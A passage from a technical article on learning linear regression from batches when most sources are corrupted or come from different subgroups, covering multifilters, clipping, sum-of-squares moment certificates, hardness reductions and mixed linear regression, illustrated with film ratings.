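of the total weight. In at least one of the new sets, the good batches therefore lose weight at least 24·log₂(2/α) times more slowly than the set as a whole. The gradual reductions have the same property. For α = 0.1, the factor is about 104, so a step that removes 10 per cent of the total weight costs the good batches at most about 0.1 per cent.

A suitable cut may not exist if the numbers form one broad cluster without gaps. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that when no suitable cut exists, the share of the weight more than s from the median is at most of order log(2/α)/s². Summing the contributions to the variance from all distances up to about 1/α gives at most order log²(2/α), so a cut must exist if the variance inside the interval is larger. The factor log²(2/α) in the algorithm's test and the logarithms in its batch length and error come from this bound.

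These constants make the formal requirements demanding. In the four-group example, cutting off a quarter of the weight needs a margin of 24 standard deviations. Neighbouring groups are one star apart, so R can be only about half a star. The standard deviation of an honest user's gradient must therefore be about 0.02 stars, which takes about 7,000 ratings per user, although the groups would already look distinct on a graph with 100 ratings per user.

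### Keeping the good batches and limiting the list

The algorithm cannot determine from the data which of two new sets is cleaner, so it processes both. The analysis follows the branch that loses few good batches at every split. The total weight on this branch can halve only about log₂(2/α) times (4.3 for α = 0.1) before it falls below αm/2. During each halving, the good batches lose a fraction of their weight of order 1/log₂(2/α). Over the whole branch, they lose at most a quarter of it, so the branch always ends with an accurate vector.

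The splits could still produce an enormous number of sets because the sets overlap. To prevent this, the multifilter requires the squares of the two new sets' total weights to add up to no more than the square of the original set's total weight. Two sets with 70 per cent of the weight each are acceptable, even though they share 40 per cent of it, because 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Two sets with 75 per cent each would exceed the limit, since their squares add up to about 1.13.

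The initial set has a total weight of m, so the squared weights of all the final sets add up to at most m². Each final set has a weight of at least αm/2 and contributes at least α²m²/4 to this sum. There can therefore be at most

4/α²

final sets, and the list has at most that many vectors. The limit is 64 for α = 1/4 and 400 for α = 0.1.

This also limits the running time. Each use of the multifilter sets the weight of at least one more batch to zero in every new set, so no branch has more than m steps. The total number of calls is at most of order m/α², or about a million for 10,000 batches and α = 0.1. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect their mean estimator to take far fewer steps on reasonable data, because similar filters for a corrupted minority take far fewer than the worst case.

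### Why clipping is necessary

The comparison of variances assumes that the good batches in the dataset vary about as much as their distribution predicts, in every direction and at every w the algorithm might reach. But with a finite dataset, some choices of direction and w line up exactly with one unusual honest sample.

A sample with d features of unit variance has length about √d. If w − w* has length D and points in the sample's direction, the sample's prediction is off by about D√d. The sample's gradient is this residual times the sample, so it has length about D·d. In an average over N honest samples, the square of this one gradient contributes D²d²/N, which stays at the normal level of D² only if N is of order d². With 10,000 features, that is 100 million honest samples.

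Clipping leaves the gradient unchanged if the residual w·x − y lies between −κ and κ. Otherwise, it replaces the residual in the gradient with κ or −κ, whichever has the same sign. This is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones.

With κ of order D, the unusual sample's gradient has length at most about D√d. Its contribution falls to D²d/N, which is harmless once N is of order d. The full proof by Das and colleagues requires a number of good batches proportional to d·log d, with further factors depending on n and α. Without clipping, the same approach would need at least order d² samples.

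### Choosing the clipping level

Clipping gives little protection against unusual samples if κ is too large, and it hides real errors if κ is too small. Suppose w is off by ten stars on a feature that is always 1 or −1, and κ is 0.1 stars. No gradient can be longer than 0.1, so the good batches look much as they would if w were nearly correct.

The right level is of order ‖w − w*‖ plus a multiple of σ. Das and colleagues prove that at a suitable level, the expected clipped gradient has a length of at least

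11‖w − w*‖/(16C₃) − σ·log(2/α)/(8√(nα)),

where C₃ is the condition number of the inputs. Clipping therefore leaves most of the signal from a large error intact. However, the distance ‖w − w*‖ is unknown, and it changes whenever w changes. The stationary point w also depends on κ, so the algorithm has to find both together.

The algorithm starts without clipping and finds a stationary point. It then calculates a new clipping level from the average loss at that point. The new level is a constant times the square root of that loss or a constant times σ, whichever is larger. If the new level is less than half the old one, the algorithm adopts it and finds a new stationary point. Otherwise, it stops and keeps the current level and point. The level at least halves in every round but the first and last, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the largest label to σ.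 If that ratio is a million, the search takes a little over 20 rounds.

The resulting κ matches the typical size of the residuals in the weighted set, but bad batches may have distorted those residuals. The algorithm therefore makes another check before it examines the gradients. For each batch, it computes the average absolute residual

v = (1/n)·Σᵢ|w·xᵢ − yᵢ|.

Good batches have similar values of v because each value is an average over n independent samples. The algorithm estimates their normal variation from a rough upper estimate of v for good batches. This estimate is the value that only a total batch weight of αm/4 exceeds, which is 250 for m = 10,000 batches and α = 0.1. If a set keeps three quarters of the 1,000 good batches, at least this much good weight lies at or above the good batches' median, so the estimate cannot fall below that median.

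If v varies too much across the set, the algorithm applies the multifilter to the values of v. Otherwise, the average of v is within constant factors of the typical prediction error caused by w − w*, plus or minus a multiple of σ. Both κ and the algorithm's estimate of the normal gradient variance are then reliable enough for the main test.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Das and colleagues uses the assumptions from the first section, with C as the constant in the fourth-moment condition and C₃ as the limit on the condition number. The features are also on a scale where the largest value of E[(x·u)²] over directions u of length one is 1. For any α, each batch must have at least order

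C₃²C²·log²(2/α)/α

samples. With enough good batches, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns at most 4/α² vectors. With probability at least 1 − 4/d², at least one of them is within a distance of order

C₃C·σ·log(2/α)/√(nα)

of w*.

If α = 0.1 and we set all constants, including C and C₃, to 1, the minimum batch length is about 90, and the single-sample limit from the previous section, σ/(α√log(1/α)), is 6.6σ.

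| Samples per batch | Error of the best entry | Single-sample limit divided by this error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.0σ | 6.6 |
| 400 | 0.47σ | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.30σ | 22 |
| 4,000 | 0.15σ | 44 |

If σ is one star, an error of 0.3 stars could be useful for film ratings. Batches can achieve a lower error than the single-sample limit because a wrong vector is much less likely to fit a whole batch by chance than a single sample. If it fits one sample in ten, it fits all the samples in only one of every ten billion batches of ten.

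At these batch lengths, the algorithm has an advantage only when there are many more features than samples in a batch, for example if 10,000 features describe each film. Otherwise, as with the running example's 100 features and 1,000 ratings per user, we could fit a few dozen randomly chosen users separately and return all the results as a list. The theorem gives no guarantee for users with only four ratings, because even at α = 1/4 it requires about 17, ignoring constant factors.

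The number of good batches must be at least of order

d·n²·log d · (C_p√(nα)/log(2/α))^(8/(p−1)).

The exponent p describes the tails of the noise. The theorem assumes that the average of |noise|^p is at most C_p·σ^p for some p of at least 2. Bounded variance guarantees this for p = 2, but a larger p reduces the last factor. If α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and C_p = 1, the factor is about 15,000 for p = 2 and 11 for p = 5. For Gaussian noise, the factor disappears.

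With Gaussian noise, d = 10,000 and n = 90, the formula gives about 750 million good batches, again ignoring constants. Few services have that many users. But by the same kind of estimate, the first polynomial-time algorithm for single samples would need about 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ samples. The theorem shows that this many good batches are enough, not that they are necessary.

### Why random groups of samples are not enough

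The theorem relies on each good source supplying a whole batch. Grouping single samples at random doesn't give the same benefit. With α = 0.1, a random group of ten samples has a one in ten billion chance of being entirely good, and on average nine of the ten are bad.

Pourali, Hashemian and Ardeshir-Larijani (2025), in *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching*, propose assigning single samples to artificial batches by random hashing. They state that a list with length of order 1/α then contains a vector whose error shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. This guarantee cannot be correct as stated, because it contradicts the single-sample limit above, which applies to every algorithm with a list of polynomial length.

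### What the theorem leaves unsatisfied

The list can have up to 4/α² entries, although a list of order 1/α is enough in principle. For α = 0.1, that means up to 400 entries instead of about ten. In mean estimation, one can shorten the list by keeping only candidates that are far apart, but regression requires a different test, which later work provided.

The algorithm also needs α and σ as inputs, along with the constants that describe the tails of the inputs and noise. Entering too small an α is safe but weakens the guarantee. If the true value is 0.1 and we enter 0.05, the limit on the list's size rises from 400 to 1,600, the minimum batch length from 90 to about 270, and the error at n = 1,000 from 0.30σ to 0.52σ. If we enter too large an α, the guarantee no longer applies, because the set that contains the good batches may have too little weight for the algorithm to keep it. Overstating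 σ increases the error bound in proportion. If we understate σ, good batches may look too variable, and the multifilter may remove them.

The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. For Gaussian inputs with C = 3 and C₃ = 1, one explicit condition requires about 207,000 samples per batch at α = 0.1, times another constant that Das and colleagues leave unspecified. Their clipping level is at least 181 times the average absolute residual in the set, so it would almost never affect an honest sample. Anyone implementing the method would have to choose much smaller constants, which the theorem would not cover.

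The need for batches of length of order 1/α is harder to avoid. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that it is inherent in the approach, and that a natural alternative has the same problem. For uncorrelated features with unit variance, the average of y·x over a good batch has mean w*. One could therefore estimate w* with a list-decodable mean estimator, subtract the predictions from the labels and repeat. When w* is large compared with the noise, the standard deviation of this average is of order ‖w*‖/√n, so an estimator that relies only on variances has an error of order ‖w*‖/√(nα). Each round must at least halve the remaining error, which again requires n well above 1/α. Using shorter batches requires information about the good data beyond its variance.

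## How small can the batches be?

Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) use higher moments of the good data to reduce the required batch length from order 1/α to order α^(−δ) for any fixed δ > 0. Their method requires stronger assumptions about the inputs, and the number of batches and the computing time rise steeply as δ shrinks.

### What higher moments add

The moment of order 2t of a quantity with mean zero is the average of its 2t-th power, so t = 1 gives the variance. Suppose each good batch supplies one vector, and in every direction the moment of order 2t around the mean is at most s^(2t). If a fraction α of these vectors had an average at distance D from the overall mean, they would contribute at least αD^(2t) to the moment in that direction. Therefore

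D ≤ s·α^(−1/(2t)).

As in mean estimation with only a variance bound, D indicates how accurate we can expect a learner to be. Higher moments help most in limiting D when good sources are very rare. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.01, the variance limits D to 10, the fourth moment to 4.2 and the 24th moment to 3.7. For α = 10⁻⁶, the three limits are 1,000, 42 and 5.4.

### One round of the algorithm

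The algorithm reduces each batch to the average of y·x from the end of the previous section,

z = (1/n)·Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The mean of z over good batches can be far from w* if the features are correlated. For example, if "superhero film" and "based on a comic" have a correlation of 0.98 and true weights of 1 and −1, the mean of z has the entries 0.02 and −0.02, a fiftieth of the right values. Transforming the features can remove the correlation, but this requires knowing their covariance.

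The algorithm estimates the mean with a list-decoding method from *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (Kothari and Steinhardt, 2017). If the good vectors' moments of order 2t are at most s^(2t), and those bounds have a certificate of the kind described below, the method returns a list of on the order of 1/α vectors. At least one is within order s·α^(−3/t) of the good vectors' mean. The exponent is worse than the 1/(2t) in the calculation above, but the method runs in polynomial time for any fixed t.

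The remaining question is how large s is. Let Q be an upper bound on the moments of the inputs in every direction, up to order 4t. (The order is 4t rather than 2t because y itself depends on x, so yx contains products of two features.) Then s is of order t·Q^(1/(2t))·(σ + ‖w*‖)/√n, and the best entry on the list has an error of order

f·(σ + ‖w*‖), where f = t·Q^(1/(2t))·α^(−3/t)/√n.

The length of w* matters because z varies between honest users even if their ratings contain no noise. One user may rate films that all score highly on w*, while another rates average films. With Gaussian features, a w* of length three stars, one star of noise and 100 ratings per user, z has a standard deviation of 0.44 stars along w*, compared with 0.1 stars from noise alone.

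### Subtracting the predictions and repeating

Most of this variation disappears once we have a rough estimate. Given a candidate ŵ, the algorithm replaces each label y by y − ŵ·x. In a good batch, the new labels follow

y − ŵ·x = (w* − ŵ)·x + noise,

which is another regression problem with the shorter unknown vector w* − ŵ. The algorithm solves it in the same way and adds the result to ŵ. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart had used this kind of repetition in 2019 for single samples with a small corrupt fraction.

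Suppose f, including constants, is at most 1/4, the noise level σ is 1, and w* has length 16. Starting from the zero vector, the error bound falls from 16 to 4.25, then to 1.3, 0.58 and 0.39, before levelling off at 0.33. The proof requires only that the error halve in each round until it is of order σ, so the number of rounds is about log₂(R/σ), where R is a user-supplied upper bound on the length of w*.

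The good candidate is unknown, so the algorithm must repeat the procedure for every entry on the list, using fresh batches.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

The list-decoding method has to find groups of batches whose moments are bounded in every direction. This is easy for variances, because the largest variance over all directions is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For fourth and higher moments, even approximating the largest value over all directions is believed to be computationally hard in the worst case (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024, *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*).

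A sum-of-squares certificate avoids the search over directions. Suppose x has two independent features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The fourth moment in the direction v = (v₁, v₂) is the polynomial

v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴.

We want to show that it is at most 2 for every v of length one. It is enough to note that

2(v₁² + v₂²)² − (v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴) = (v₁² − v₂²)².

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative, which proves the bound in every direction. In general, a certificate writes the difference between the claimed bound and the moment as a sum of squares of polynomials. A computer can look for one by convex optimisation, in time polynomial in d for a fixed order.

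Some true inequalities have no such certificate. For example, the polynomial a⁴b² + a²b⁴ + 1 − 3a²b² is never negative but is not a sum of squares. Certified moments are therefore a stronger assumption than bounded moments.

Subgaussian distributions are a large class whose tails in every direction fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2024 that they all meet the extra requirement. Every subgaussian distribution has certificates for its moments of all even orders, with bounds that are only a constant factor worse per power. Many researchers had expected the opposite. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) notes that the class includes strongly log-concave distributions, which are the batch paper's example.

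Under the small-set expansion hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, for any chosen order there are distributions whose moments are of Gaussian size up to that order but which lack a good certificate even for the fourth moment. The subgaussian theorem avoids this problem because it assumes bounds on moments of every order.

### A certified inequality for batch averages

The theorem assumes certificates for the inputs x, but the algorithm needs them for the batch averages z. It also needs the certified bound to shrink as the batch length n grows, since otherwise longer batches would not help.

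The classical Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality bounds the moments of a sum of independent variables by the moments of the individual variables. The list-decoding method works with pseudo-distributions, which are guaranteed to satisfy only inequalities that have sum-of-squares proofs of limited degree. The usual proofs of Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund are not of this kind, so Diakonikolas and colleagues gave what they describe as the first sum-of-squares proof of it.

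The argument counts the terms whose mean can be nonzero. The fourth power of a sum of 100 independent variables with mean zero expands into 100⁴ = 100 million products. A product has mean zero if any variable appears in it exactly once, which leaves only the 100 fourth powers and 29,700 products of two squares. Each of these 29,800 products has a mean no larger than the largest individual fourth moment, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which has a sum-of-squares proof.

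Dividing the sum's fourth moment by 100⁴ gives the fourth moment of the average, which is about 3/10,000 of that of a single value. In general, the moment of order 2t of an average of n values falls in proportion to 1/nᵗ, so its typical deviation falls as 1/√n.

### Keeping the list short

Each round replaces every candidate with about 1/α new ones. If α = 0.01, the list would grow from 100 entries to 10,000 and then to a million. The algorithm therefore prunes the list after every round.

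In mean estimation, one can test a candidate by checking whether enough of the data lies close to it. The corresponding test here would check whether the vectors z lie close to a candidate w. This works poorly when w* is long, because the vectors then vary a lot even around w* itself.

Diakonikolas and colleagues instead compare how well the candidates fit whole batches. A candidate w passes if the algorithm can give each batch a weight between 0 and 1 such that:

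- the total weight is at least 0.9αm
- for every distant rival w′ on the list, the batches that w′ fits at least as well as w carry at most a fraction α/20 of the total weight.

Here "fit" means the sum of squared errors over the batch. The conditions are linear in the weights, so a linear program can check them.

A candidate close to w* passes if each good batch gets weight 1 and every other batch gets weight 0. A rival far from this candidate is also far from w*, and with long enough batches it fits a good batch better than the candidate with probability at most α/40. The comparison has to leave out nearby rivals because two almost equally good candidates might each fit about half of the good batches better, and both would fail if compared with each other.

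From the candidates that pass, the algorithm keeps a set whose members are all far apart from each other. This set must be small. If w₁ and w₂ are both in it, then on any batch that has weight for both, one of them fits at least as well as the other, so the batch counts against the other's limit. The shared weight is therefore at most α/20 times the sum of their total weights.

With 10,000 batches and α = 0.1, each candidate needs a total weight of at least 900, so twelve candidates would need at least 10,800. Overlaps could account for at most 5.5 per cent of this, which means the twelve would need more than 10,200 different batches when only 10,000 exist. The list can therefore have at most 11 entries, compared with the gradient method's limit of 400.

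Pruning may discard the best candidate and keep a nearby one, which increases the error by a constant factor. It also needs on the order of 1/α³ batches, up to logarithmic factors, because the algorithm has to measure small fractions of the good batches accurately. The pruning result applies to any list that contains a good entry, so pruning could also shorten the gradient method's list if the inputs meet the stronger assumptions.

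### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the inputs have identity covariance and bounded fourth moments, and that their moments up to order 4t have certified bounds of at most Q. The noise is Gaussian, the user supplies α, σ and R, and the adversary is the mild one from the first section, whose bad batches cannot depend on the good ones. Each batch must have a length of order

t²·Q^(2/t)·α^(−6/t).

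Given enough batches, the algorithm returns a list with a length of order 1/α. With high probability, at least one entry is within a distance of order

t·Q^(1/t)·σ·α^(−3/t)/√n

of w*. At the minimum batch length, this error is of order σ, and it falls as 1/√n for longer batches.

The batch length improves on 1/α only when t > 6. At t = 12, it is proportional to 1/√α. The table sets all constants to 1 and uses log²(2/α)/α for the gradient method of Das and colleagues.

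| Good fraction α | Gradient method | Higher moments, t = 12, with Q^(2/t) set to 1 | Higher moments, t = 12, Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,800 | 1,440 | 150 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 210 million | 144,000 | 15 billion |

If we ignore Q, the new method halves the required batch length for α = 0.01 and makes it almost 1,500 times shorter for α = 10⁻⁶. The error bound at a given n improves by factors of 1.4 and 38, respectively.

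However, Q is large. For t = 12, it has to bound the 48th moment, which is about 10³⁰ for a Gaussian, so Q^(2/t) is about 100,000. With this factor included, the new bound is lower only when α is below about one in a billion. Choosing other inputs doesn't help if d is much larger than t², because inputs with identity covariance have an average squared length of d, which makes their high moments along a typical direction at least about as large as a Gaussian's.

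Rare features make Q^(2/t) even larger. If one film in a thousand has some feature, and we scale that feature to unit variance, its 48th moment is about 10⁶⁹ and Q^(2/t) is about 3 × 10¹¹. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the batch length depends on α, but it does not show that the method beats the gradient method at realistic sizes.

### Shorter batches need more computation

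The required number of batches is of order

((td)^O(t)/α + 1/α³)·log(R/σ),

up to further logarithms. The exponent grows with t because moments of order 2t involve d^(2t) products of features, and the certificates for the good distribution must still hold, up to a constant factor, for the batches actually collected. With 100 features and t = 12, there are 10⁴⁸ such products. The proof uses (4td)^(8t)/(Qα) batches for this step, which is about 10³²⁵ for Gaussian inputs and α = 0.01.

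This number is far larger than any real dataset, but its exponent depends only on t. For the known single-sample algorithms, the exponent is a power of 1/α, so no fixed power of d bounds the resources they need as good data become rarer. Here we can fix t = 12, and the resources needed are polynomial in both d and 1/α however small α is.

Diakonikolas and colleagues consider this flexibility useful because an algorithm's designer usually cannot control how many samples each source provides. If the batches are short, one can choose a larger t, which requires more batches and more computing time. Raising t from 12 to 60 makes the batch length scale as α^(−1/10) instead of α^(−1/2), and multiplies the exponent of d by five.

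One can also let t grow as α shrinks. Setting t = log(1/α) makes α^(−6/t) equal to the constant e⁶, so the batch length is of order log²(1/α) as long as Q^(2/t) stays bounded. The running time becomes quasi-polynomial, with an exponent of order log(1/α). Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this as the first algorithm for such short batches that takes less than exponential time.

The batch length also depends on the condition on Q. For subgaussian inputs in many dimensions, Q^(2/t) grows like t⁴, so the theorem's formula gives a batch length of order log⁶(1/α) instead. This is less than any fixed power of 1/α once α is small enough, but at α = 10⁻⁶, log⁶(1/α) is about seven million, which is more than 1/α.

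### Why very short batches are probably hard

A simple reduction suggests that efficient algorithms cannot work with much shorter batches. Suppose a fraction a of single samples is good. If we group the samples at random into batches of n, each batch is entirely good with probability

α = aⁿ.

We can then give these artificial batches to any algorithm for the batch problem. If the algorithm works when only a fraction aⁿ of the batches are good, it also solves the single-sample problem.

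For example, an algorithm that could handle batches of six samples when one batch in a million is good could also handle single samples when a tenth of them are good, because 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. The reduction covers the corrupted-majority case as long as a, the fraction of good single samples, is below one half, or equivalently n is below log₂(1/α). For α = 10⁻⁶, the reduction works for any n up to 19.

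The SQ lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues from 2021 is evidence that the single-sample problem is hard, with a complexity whose exponent grows at least like 1/√a. Extending the higher-moment algorithm to batches much shorter than log(1/α), still with an exponent of order log(1/α), would contradict that evidence. For example, if n = 5 and a = 10⁻⁸, then α = 10⁻⁴⁰, and the algorithm's exponent would be of order log(10⁴⁰), or about 92, while the SQ bound requires one of order 10,000. Constants could change both numbers, but 1/√a grows much faster than 5·log(1/a) as a shrinks.

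The reduction also carries over the limit on accuracy, which applies even with unlimited computing time. If the list may have up to about 1/α entries and d is large enough, no algorithm can guarantee an error far below

σ·α^(−1/n)/√log(1/α).

With α = 10⁻⁶, this is 2.7σ for n = 6 and 27σ for n = 3, ignoring constants.

Pourali and colleagues' guarantee for randomly hashed samples contradicts the single-sample limit, and one step of its proof fails. That step takes a coordinate-wise median over blocks of hashed groups and relies on an inequality that holds only if at least 80 per cent of the blocks are good. Random grouping cannot ensure this when most samples are bad.

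### The range that remains unsettled

The table leaves out constants, and its third row treats Q^(2/t) as bounded.

| Batch length n | Value for α = 10⁻⁶ | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1/α, up to logarithms | 1,000,000 | Polynomial time with the gradient method |
| α^(−δ) for a fixed δ | 1,000 for δ = 1/2 | Polynomial time with higher moments, with an exponent of order 1/δ |
| log²(1/α) | 190 | Quasi-polynomial time with higher moments |
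| Between log(1/α) and log²(1/α) | 14 to 190 | No algorithm faster than exponential time, and no evidence that one is impossible |
| Well below log(1/α) | Well below 14 | SQ evidence against efficient algorithms |

On their conference poster, Diakonikolas and colleagues ask how short batches can be for a polynomial-time algorithm to work, and the question still appears to be open. The minimum length could be as low as order log(1/α), or it could grow faster than any power of log(1/α). The random-grouping reduction can't settle this, because its single samples are mostly good once n exceeds log₂(1/α). Evidence of hardness in that range would have to use an adversary who designs whole batches.

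## What if the other sources are honest but different?

The methods for a corrupted majority assume nothing about the batches outside the group they are trying to learn. This is more caution than we need if every user is honest and they simply have different tastes. The task is then mixed linear regression. The sources fall into k subgroups, subgroup i makes up a share pᵢ of them, and a source in that subgroup supplies samples with

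y = wᵢ·x + noise.

The sources have no group labels, so the learner has to find all k vectors, or at least the vector of every subgroup whose share of the sources is α or more. If 10,000 users divide equally into 16 taste groups, each group has 625 users and α = 1/16.

### Why honest subgroups are easier

An honest user's samples all come from one distribution, so any two of them reflect the same tastes on average, but a fake user's samples need not. For example, horror fans tend to rate any two horror films above average, while a fake account can rate one a star higher than expected and the other a star lower. Each rating looks ordinary, but enough of these contradictory pairs can cancel the evidence that horror fans exist. The fastest algorithms for honest subgroups rely on there being no such pairs.

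Honesty also helps when each source supplies only one sample, but Jain and colleagues note that this case is NP-hard in general even for two subgroups. Probably no efficient algorithm handles every input distribution, so most research has assumed Gaussian inputs. Until recently, the running time of every known algorithm either grew faster than any power of k or depended on another quantity that can make it unbounded. Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, gave the first algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both d and k when the noise is not too small. By contrast, in the SQ lower bound for a corrupted majority, the exponent of d keeps growing as good data become rarer.

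The new algorithm learns the distribution of the pairs (x, y) to within total variation distance ε. It can generate realistic new samples but does not return the k regression vectors. When these vectors have length at most 1, the number of samples it needs includes a factor of 1/ε raised to a power of order 1/σ². This exponent is modest for σ = 1 but of order 100 for σ = 0.1. With batches, an algorithm can recover the vectors themselves without requiring Gaussian inputs.

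### Many tiny batches and a few longer ones

Kong and colleagues showed that batches of two samples can supply most of the information if a few sources have somewhat larger batches. They assume that all sources draw their inputs from the same distribution, with uncorrelated features of unit variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They also assume that any two regression vectors are at least a distance Δ apart, on a scale where the labels have a standard deviation of at most 1.

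Their algorithm begins by reducing the number of dimensions. However many features there are, k vectors span a subspace of at most k dimensions. Take two samples from the same user and form the matrix (y₁x₁)(y₂x₂)ᵀ, whose entries are the products of each entry of y₁x₁ with each entry of y₂x₂. If the user belongs to subgroup i, its expected value is wᵢwᵢᵀ. The average over all users therefore approaches

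p₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + p_k w_k w_kᵀ,

and the main directions of this matrix span the subspace. For k equal and well-separated subgroups, this step takes on the order of dk² samples in total, and two per user are enough.

The algorithm then projects the medium batches onto the subspace, estimates the distance between every pair of users' regression vectors, and groups users whose vectors are close. About k^(3/2) medium batches of about √k samples each are enough for this step. Finally, the algorithm assigns many additional small batches, each with on the order of log k samples, to the group that fits them best, and runs least squares within each group.

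Suppose there are 10,000 features and 100 subgroups. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method needs 100 million samples from tiny batches and 1,000 medium batches of ten samples each. A user who learns alone would need about 10,000 samples.

Halving the separation Δ makes the medium batches four times as long and the batches for the final step up to 16 times as long. In the worst case, it also multiplies the number of samples needed to find the subspace by 64.

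*Global Convergence of Federated Learning for Mixed Regression* (Su, Xu and Yang, 2022) uses a similar division of labour for devices that train a model together. A few "anchor" clients with on the order of k samples each provide rough estimates of the vectors. All clients, including those with only a handful of samples, then alternate between guessing which subgroup they belong to and improving that subgroup's vector.

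### The product of two half-batches

The search for the subspace and the comparison of users both multiply two independent estimates of the same quantity. To see why this helps, suppose a coin toss gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0. The square of one toss is always 1, but the product of two separate tosses is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so it averages to 0, which is the square of the mean.

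The advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose each sample gives a vector in ℓ dimensions with mean z, and its entries are uncorrelated with variance s². We want to know whether z is zero, for instance because the vector measures the difference between two users. If a is the average over all n samples in a batch, then

E‖a‖² = ‖z‖² + ℓs²/n.

The last term is there because each of the ℓ entries has a random error with variance s²/n. Squaring makes all of these errors positive, so the squared length is above zero even if the two users have identical tastes.

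Now split the batch in half and let a and b be the averages of the two halves. They are independent, so the expected value of their product is

E[a·b] = E[a]·E[b] = ‖z‖².

The noise term disappears because an error in a is equally likely to be paired with an error of the same sign or the opposite sign in b.

The product still varies by chance. If z = 0, each of the ℓ entries contributes a product with mean zero and variance (2s²/n)². These contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to ℓ(2s²/n)², and the standard deviation of a·b is

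2√ℓ·s²/n.

To detect a difference of length ‖z‖ = εs with the product, we need ε²s² to be well above the product's noise, so n must be well above 2√ℓ/ε². With the squared length, the noise term falls below ε²s² only when n is above ℓ/ε². The product reduces the necessary batch length from order ℓ to order √ℓ. The table is for n = 100 and s = 1.

| Dimensions ℓ | Noise term in the squared length | Standard deviation of the half-batch product |
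|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 |

Subtracting ℓs²/n from the squared length would also remove the bias, but only if we knew s² precisely, and s² depends on the unknown noise and can differ between subgroups. In 1,600 dimensions, a 10 per cent error in s² would leave a bias of 1.6, twice the standard deviation of the product.

Comparing two users at a time cannot do much better than this. Kong and colleagues point out that about √k samples are needed just to decide whether two batches in k dimensions have the same regression vector or clearly different ones.

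### Learning one subgroup at a time

Jain and colleagues combine the same device with gradient descent. Their algorithm picks one medium batch and estimates w*, the regression vector of the subgroup that batch came from (the target subgroup). Starting from w = 0, it repeatedly estimates the target subgroup's average gradient at the current w and steps in the opposite direction.

The chosen batch has far too few samples to estimate this gradient accurately. With 16 samples and 100 features, the error in the average would be about √(100/16) = 2.5 times the standard deviation of a single sample in one direction. The algorithm therefore has to find other users whose data it can also use, which it does in four steps.

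The algorithm first sets the clipping level κ, which caps the residuals. Das and colleagues had to search for κ because they could not be sure that any particular batch was good. Here the chosen batch belongs to the target subgroup by definition, so the algorithm can calculate κ from the typical size of that batch's residuals.

The next step is to find a small subspace that contains most of the target's gradient. For each small batch, the algorithm calculates one clipped gradient from each half and multiplies them to form a matrix, as Kong and colleagues do with yx. If zᵢ is the average clipped gradient of subgroup i at the current w, the mean of these matrices is

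p₁z₁z₁ᵀ + … + p_k z_k z_kᵀ.

The algorithm keeps the ℓ strongest directions of this matrix. If k is small, ℓ = k is enough to include every subgroup's gradient.

If there are many subgroups, or even infinitely many, it is enough to keep a number of directions proportional to 1/α. Clipping limits the length of every zᵢ to some value L, so the strengths of all directions (the eigenvalues of the matrix) add up to at most L². Any direction outside the strongest ℓ can therefore have a strength of at most L²/(ℓ + 1). Let v be the part of the target's gradient that the subspace misses. The target subgroup alone gives the direction of v a strength of at least α‖v‖², so

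‖v‖² ≤ L²/((ℓ + 1)α).

For α = 1/16, keeping 63 directions ensures that v is no longer than L/2, and keeping 1,599 ensures that it is no longer than L/10. These figures assume that the algorithm knows the matrix exactly. In practice it has to estimate the matrix, which is why it needs many small batches.

The algorithm then tests which medium batches have nearly the same average gradient as the chosen one. For each medium batch, it projects the clipped gradients onto the ℓ directions and subtracts those of the chosen batch. It does this on two separate parts of the data and takes the dot product of the two differences. If the result is small, it keeps the batch. By the calculation above, the test needs on the order of √ℓ samples per batch.

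Finally, it averages the projected gradients of the batches that passed, using samples not used in the test. Suppose 16 batches pass and each contributes 16 samples to the average. In a 16-dimensional subspace, the error is √(16/256), or 0.25 times the standard deviation of a single sample. Without the subspace, it would be 0.63 times with 100 features and 6.3 times with 10,000.

Each round multiplies the distance between w and w* by at most 1 − 1/(2C₃), plus a small error proportional to σ, where C₃ is an upper bound on the condition number. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of C₃·log(‖w*‖/σ) rounds. It uses fresh data in every round and takes medians over parts of the data to guard against extreme values.

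To find the other subgroups, the algorithm repeats the procedure with other randomly chosen medium batches. With 16 equal subgroups, 90 choices are enough to include a batch from every subgroup with probability at least 95 per cent. The resulting list contains on the order of 1/α vectors, up to logarithmic factors, and some of them are near-duplicates.

### Why the inputs can differ and the vectors can be close

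Two subgroups can have different true weights but the same average of yx. For a single feature x, such as how dark a film is, subgroup A might have variance 1 and a true weight of 2. Subgroup B, which watches a wider range of films, might have variance 4 and a true weight of 0.5. The average of yx is the variance times the weight, so it is 2 in both. A method that compares users by this average cannot distinguish the subgroups, and it gives the wrong weight for B.

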